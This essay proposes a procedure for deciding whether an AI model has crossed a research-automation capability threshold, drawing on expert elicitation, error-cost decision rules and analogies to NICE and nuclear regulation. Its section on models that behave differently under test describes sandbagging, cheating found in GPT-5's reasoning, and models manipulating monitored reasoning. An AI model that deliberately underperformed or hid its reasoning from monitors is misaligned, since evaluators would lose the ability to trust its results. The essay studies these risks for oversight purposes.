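Suppose a laboratory has trained a new model and wants its researchers to start using it next week. The laboratory has a capability threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can complete, without help, more than half of the research tasks that take a skilled person two to four hours. If the model crosses the threshold, a person must approve every change AI agents make to training or monitoring code, and the laboratory must log everything the agents do. A proper test will take two months. The case is invented, but companies already estimate quantities like the share of tasks a model can complete.

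OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well AI agents do the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

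The October figure is just below the invented threshold, but it would be a poor basis for a determination because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a laboratory's tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with these success rates would complete 52% of them, which is above the threshold. If only a third were monitoring tasks, the same model would complete 43% and fall below it.

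### The reference case

A reference case for this determination would fix the task mix and the other choices that can move the result:

| Choice | Standard method |
|---|---|
| Task sample | 200 two-to-four-hour tasks, drawn at random from all the laboratory's research work in the past three months, including work that researchers kept for themselves |
| Comparator | The time a skilled researcher needs without AI |
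| Meaning of "unaided" | No human help after the first instruction |
| Success | Independent graders would use the result without correcting it |
| Unclear outcomes | Failures in the main result, successes in a second one |
| Testing effort | At least the tools, attempts and computing power that researchers normally give their agents |
| Time horizon | Three months, or until the laboratory adopts a more capable model |
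| Reporting | Results for each kind of work, with every exclusion and departure shown |

The sample comes from real work because benchmarks can give very different results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

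For the comparator, testers could time human experts on the same tasks they give to models, as Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The experts have to work without AI. Otherwise, as the tools improved, a three-hour task would become a one-hour task and drop out of the sample just as models learned to do it.

The definition of "unaided" matters just as much. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses another measure and estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Leading means completing most of a task under human supervision. Neither definition is wrong, but a laboratory that could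 choose between them after seeing the results could choose the one that gave the determination it wanted.

OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 80 of the 200 sampled tasks succeed, 70 fail and 50 are uncertain. The success rate is 53% if the uncertain tasks are left out, 40% if they count as failures and 65% if they count as successes. Readers need the last two figures to see how much the graders' uncertainty could change the result.

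The time horizon is short because results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's estimate rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, or about 3.3 points a month. At that pace, a laboratory at 44% would reach 50% in about two months. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked six months ahead but could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about capability elicitation, so the reference case sets a minimum testing effort.

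Even under these rules, a random sample represents tasks in proportion to how common they are, and a two-hour decision about which idea to pursue may matter more than fifty repairs to broken code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tried to measure this kind of judgement by having models design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could therefore pass the halfway mark on routine work while people still made the important decisions. Reporting results separately for each kind of work would at least make this visible.

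### Asking the experts

The laboratory can't wait two months for the test, so the committee that will make the determination asks three experts now. One works for the laboratory, one for an outside evaluator and one at a university. (The Medical Research Council protocol asks for at least five, but three keep the arithmetic short.) Each has used the model for a few days and seen the previous model's results. Working alone, they estimate the share of all the laboratory's two-to-four-hour tasks that the model would complete unaided. An analyst fits a bell-shaped curve to each answer and works out the chance that the share is above half:

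| Expert | Middle estimate | 90% range | Chance of more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | 40% | 32–48% | 2% |
| Outside evaluator | 40% | 27–53% | 10% |
| Academic | 45% | 29–61% | 30% |

The first two experts have the same middle estimate, but the evaluator is less sure of it and so thinks a crossing is five times as likely. Asking the experts only for their best guesses would have missed this difference.

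The equal-weight linear pool is the average of the three probabilities:

(2% + 10% + 30%) / 3 = 14%

All three experts think the model is probably below the threshold, so they would vote unanimously that it has not crossed. They would also all have ticked the same box on the form that Anthropic gave its staff, where the lowest answer was "Unlikely".

### How likely is likely enough?

A vote gives the wrong answer here because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let C be the cost of needless safeguards and L the cost of missing a crossing. L is the extra harm the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. Compared with the right choice, each mistake costs:

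| | The model has crossed | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 0 | C |
| No safeguards | L | 0 |

If the probability of a crossing is p, the expected cost of applying safeguards is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of leaving them off is p × L. Safeguards are the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

p × (C + L) > C

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a public body has decided that missing a crossing would be 19 times as bad as applying needless safeguards. Safeguards then apply when the probability of a crossing is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The pooled probability is 14%, so they apply, even though no expert thinks a crossing is likely. The expected loss is 0.14 × 19 = 2.66 times C without safeguards and 0.86 times C with them.

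The committee should check how far this result depends on the choices behind it. The median of the three probabilities is 10%, which is also above the line. Without the academic, the most worried of the three, the pooled probability would be 6%, still just above the line. The switching value for L is about six times C, because 1 / (1 + 6.14) is 14%, the pooled probability of all three. Members who disagree about whether L is 10 or 50 times C would therefore make the same decision.

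The formula assumes that the safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevented only half of it, the probability needed to justify them would rise to 10%, and if they prevented none, they would not be worth applying at any probability.

C is easier to estimate than L, and OpenAI's September report contains some evidence on it. On 7 August the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the computing power used by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Much of the hardware was evidently useful for other work, so the restrictions set OpenAI back less than the 59.2% fall suggests. The figures don't show how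 much slower or less valuable the replacement work was.

Safeguards that took agents away altogether would be far more burdensome. In a survey for OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the most advanced coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that C depends heavily on which safeguards the laboratory has to apply.

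Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes the same balance as a choice about the ratio of false negatives to false positives. They would not let such a calculation alone settle the decision while risk estimates are so unreliable. A committee could instead treat the 5% line like NICE's cost-effectiveness range, and depart from it only if it explained why.

### Reasons, consultation, appeal and review

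The committee publishes the three distributions, each expert's reasons and employer, the pooled figure, the ratio of L to C, and the name of the body that chose that ratio. Anyone who disagrees can then identify the number they dispute. An economist might think 19 is too high, while an engineer might think the academic has misunderstood how the agents work.

A 28-day consultation follows, as at NICE, but the safeguards apply from the first day. Patients usually have to wait for a drug while NICE consults, whereas the laboratory can use its model during the consultation, with people checking the agents' changes.

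The laboratory can appeal against a decision to apply safeguards, and a public body with a duty to represent people who might be harmed can appeal against a decision not to. The grounds for appeal are as narrow as NICE's. The laboratory might win if the committee had ignored the previous model's results, but not merely by arguing that its own employee's 2% was the best estimate.

The committee will also review the decision in three months, when the test results will be in. If the model completes 92 of the 200 tasks, or 46%, the 95% interval will run from about 39% to 53%. On the test alone, the chance that the true share is above half would still be around 13%, so the safeguards would stay. The committee could lift them if the model completed 88 tasks or fewer, which would bring the chance below 5%. It should publish the 88-task cutoff before the test starts, so that nobody can adjust it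 afterwards.

If the model completed 46% of 1,000 tasks, the chance that it is above the line would be less than 1%, and the laboratory could remove the safeguards. A laboratory that believes its model is below the line therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger test. It has a stronger reason to resolve the uncertainty than a drug company under NICE's managed access, because the company can sell its drug in the meantime, while the laboratory has to keep its safeguards.

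### Proposals to borrow from other industries

Others have proposed borrowing from regulated industries, usually on a larger scale. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of approval regulation for the most advanced AI, and cites Carpenter and Ezell's earlier proposal, "An FDA for AI", named after the American drug regulator. Approval regulation would determine whether a company may go ahead with a model at all, while the decision worked through here determines only which safeguards apply, so a mistake in either direction does less damage and is easier to reverse.

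*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. It finds researchers quite optimistic that national safety rules can build on proven frameworks. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on the risks, and say that AI companies' safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

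The best-known warning comes from a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held with people from AI, nuclear power and aviation. An account on the OECD's website, also called *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, gives the warning under the heading "Beware the analogy". The account presents its writers' views, not the OECD's official position. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there are few data on past incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

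That reply is fair, but novelty is only part of the problem. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so its operating record remains useful, whereas a laboratory may replace its model within months. The worked decision avoids some of this difficulty because it requires a success rate on defined tasks, which testers can measure for each new model, but the rest of the difficulty remains in L.

### Harms that are hard to compare

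AI has no equivalent of the QALY for comparing one kind of harm with another. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that even capability has no proper scale. Unlike one degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming, ten more points on a test may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another.

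A threshold can work without a scale of that kind. The committee only has to know whether the share is above half, and it doesn't matter whether the step from 40% to 50% is bigger than the step from 50% to 60%. The decision rule needs only the ratio of L to C, and a rough ratio is enough when the switching value is far from the estimate. But the committee cannot use this ratio to compare dangers. To decide whether the next $10 million should go on preventing sabotage or biological attacks, it would need a common unit.

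Older industries haven't fully solved this problem either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the maximum annual probability that different industries and countries allow for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

### Rare catastrophes and few outcomes

NICE makes many decisions a year, and each usually concerns an average over many patients. If it overestimates some drugs and underestimates others, the errors partly cancel out. But an AI catastrophe might happen only once, and later successes could not make up for it.

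The worked example partly hides this problem because the experts estimated a success rate, which is fairly ordinary. The rare event is counted in L. Suppose that missing a crossing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster 20,000 times as costly as the safeguards. The expected harm is 20 times C. Subtracting the cost of the safeguards gives an L of 19 times C, so the line is 5%. If the added chance is really 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is only twice C, L equals C, and the line rises to 50%. The committee would then leave the safeguards off, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

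The method's biggest weakness is that nobody can measure that chance directly. A regulator can reduce its dependence on the estimate by setting an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the costs. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A regulator can also give extra weight to disasters from which society could not recover. The limit and the extra weight are both value judgements, so the public body that sets the ratio should make them. Neither improves the estimate, but laboratories already rely on unstated assumptions about the chance whenever they decide that a model needs no more safeguards.

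The lack of past disasters also makes it hard to find out which experts to trust. This is less of a problem in the worked example, because the test will show within months whether the employee's 32–48% was reasonable. The laboratory can also add ten seed questions about how earlier models did on unpublished samples. If an expert gives a 10% chance of crossing in each of 20 determinations, about two should turn out to be crossings. An expert who does well on these questions may still be poor at judging the chance of a disaster, which no such record can test.

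### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

The employee in the example gave the lowest probability. The job may have influenced the answer, but employees also know the model best, so the low estimate doesn't prove bias. Koessler and colleagues warn that any threshold based on risk estimates gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using more assessors, with different backgrounds and from outside the company, and splitting a risk into steps with separate people assessing each, so that no one can easily influence the overall estimate.

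In a linear pool, one person with a reason to give a low answer can lower the result only slightly. If the employee had said 0% instead of 2%, the pool would have fallen only from 14% to about 13%. One very worried person can raise it much more. With three experts and a line of 5%, a single answer above 15% triggers the safeguards even if the other two say zero. With ten experts, that answer would have to be above 50%. A panel using a low line should therefore be large, because on a small panel the choice of one expert may settle the decision.

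Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November study, and Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The worked determination would need less secrecy, because its main result is a count of successes. OpenAI has published success rates for different kinds of research work without publishing the research itself. The sampled tasks could stay confidential to the graders, the experts and any appeal panel. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and that right should be a standard condition. Outsiders would still have to trust the graders, but they could see how many tasks the graders had found unclear.

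### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a tumour in a clinical trial, an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. The developer would then get a reassuring result from a dangerous model.

METR checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped to show that it probably was not. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that monitoring models' reasoning is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate it or finish tasks without leaving a useful trace (Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*).

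Using real tasks also lets the committee compare the model's test results with its everyday work. If the model completes 60% of comparable tasks in everyday work but only 40% in the test, something is wrong with the test, whether or not the model underperformed on purpose. A model that also hid its abilities in everyday work would pass this check, but it would be much less useful to its developer.

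Experts should widen their ranges to reflect any remaining doubt. If the employee kept a middle estimate of 40% but doubled the width of the range, the chance of a crossing would rise from 2% to about 15%, although in a vote the employee would still have said no. When the middle estimate is below the threshold, less trust in the test therefore makes safeguards more likely.

### The pace of releases

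NICE's process takes months, and a laboratory might adopt several new models in a year. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses clinical research and aviation as examples of independent oversight, accepts that rapid change keeps altering what an audit before release has to examine. It adds that there is more dispute over what an AI evaluation should measure than over the outcome of a clinical trial.

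The procedure saves time by applying safeguards first and consulting afterwards, and by using the same questions, graders' instructions and reference case for each model. The asthma exercise took seven months largely because the researchers had to design it. A panel that has already answered the same question about three earlier models could answer it for a new one in days. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a company can act on preliminary evidence when it wants to.

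A laboratory that develops models quickly might still replace each one before it is reviewed, and so never get the safeguards lifted. It would then make more sense to treat the safeguards as a permanent cost of AI research and design them to be cheap. The committee could spend its time on the next threshold up, where safeguards cost more and applying them needlessly would do more harm.
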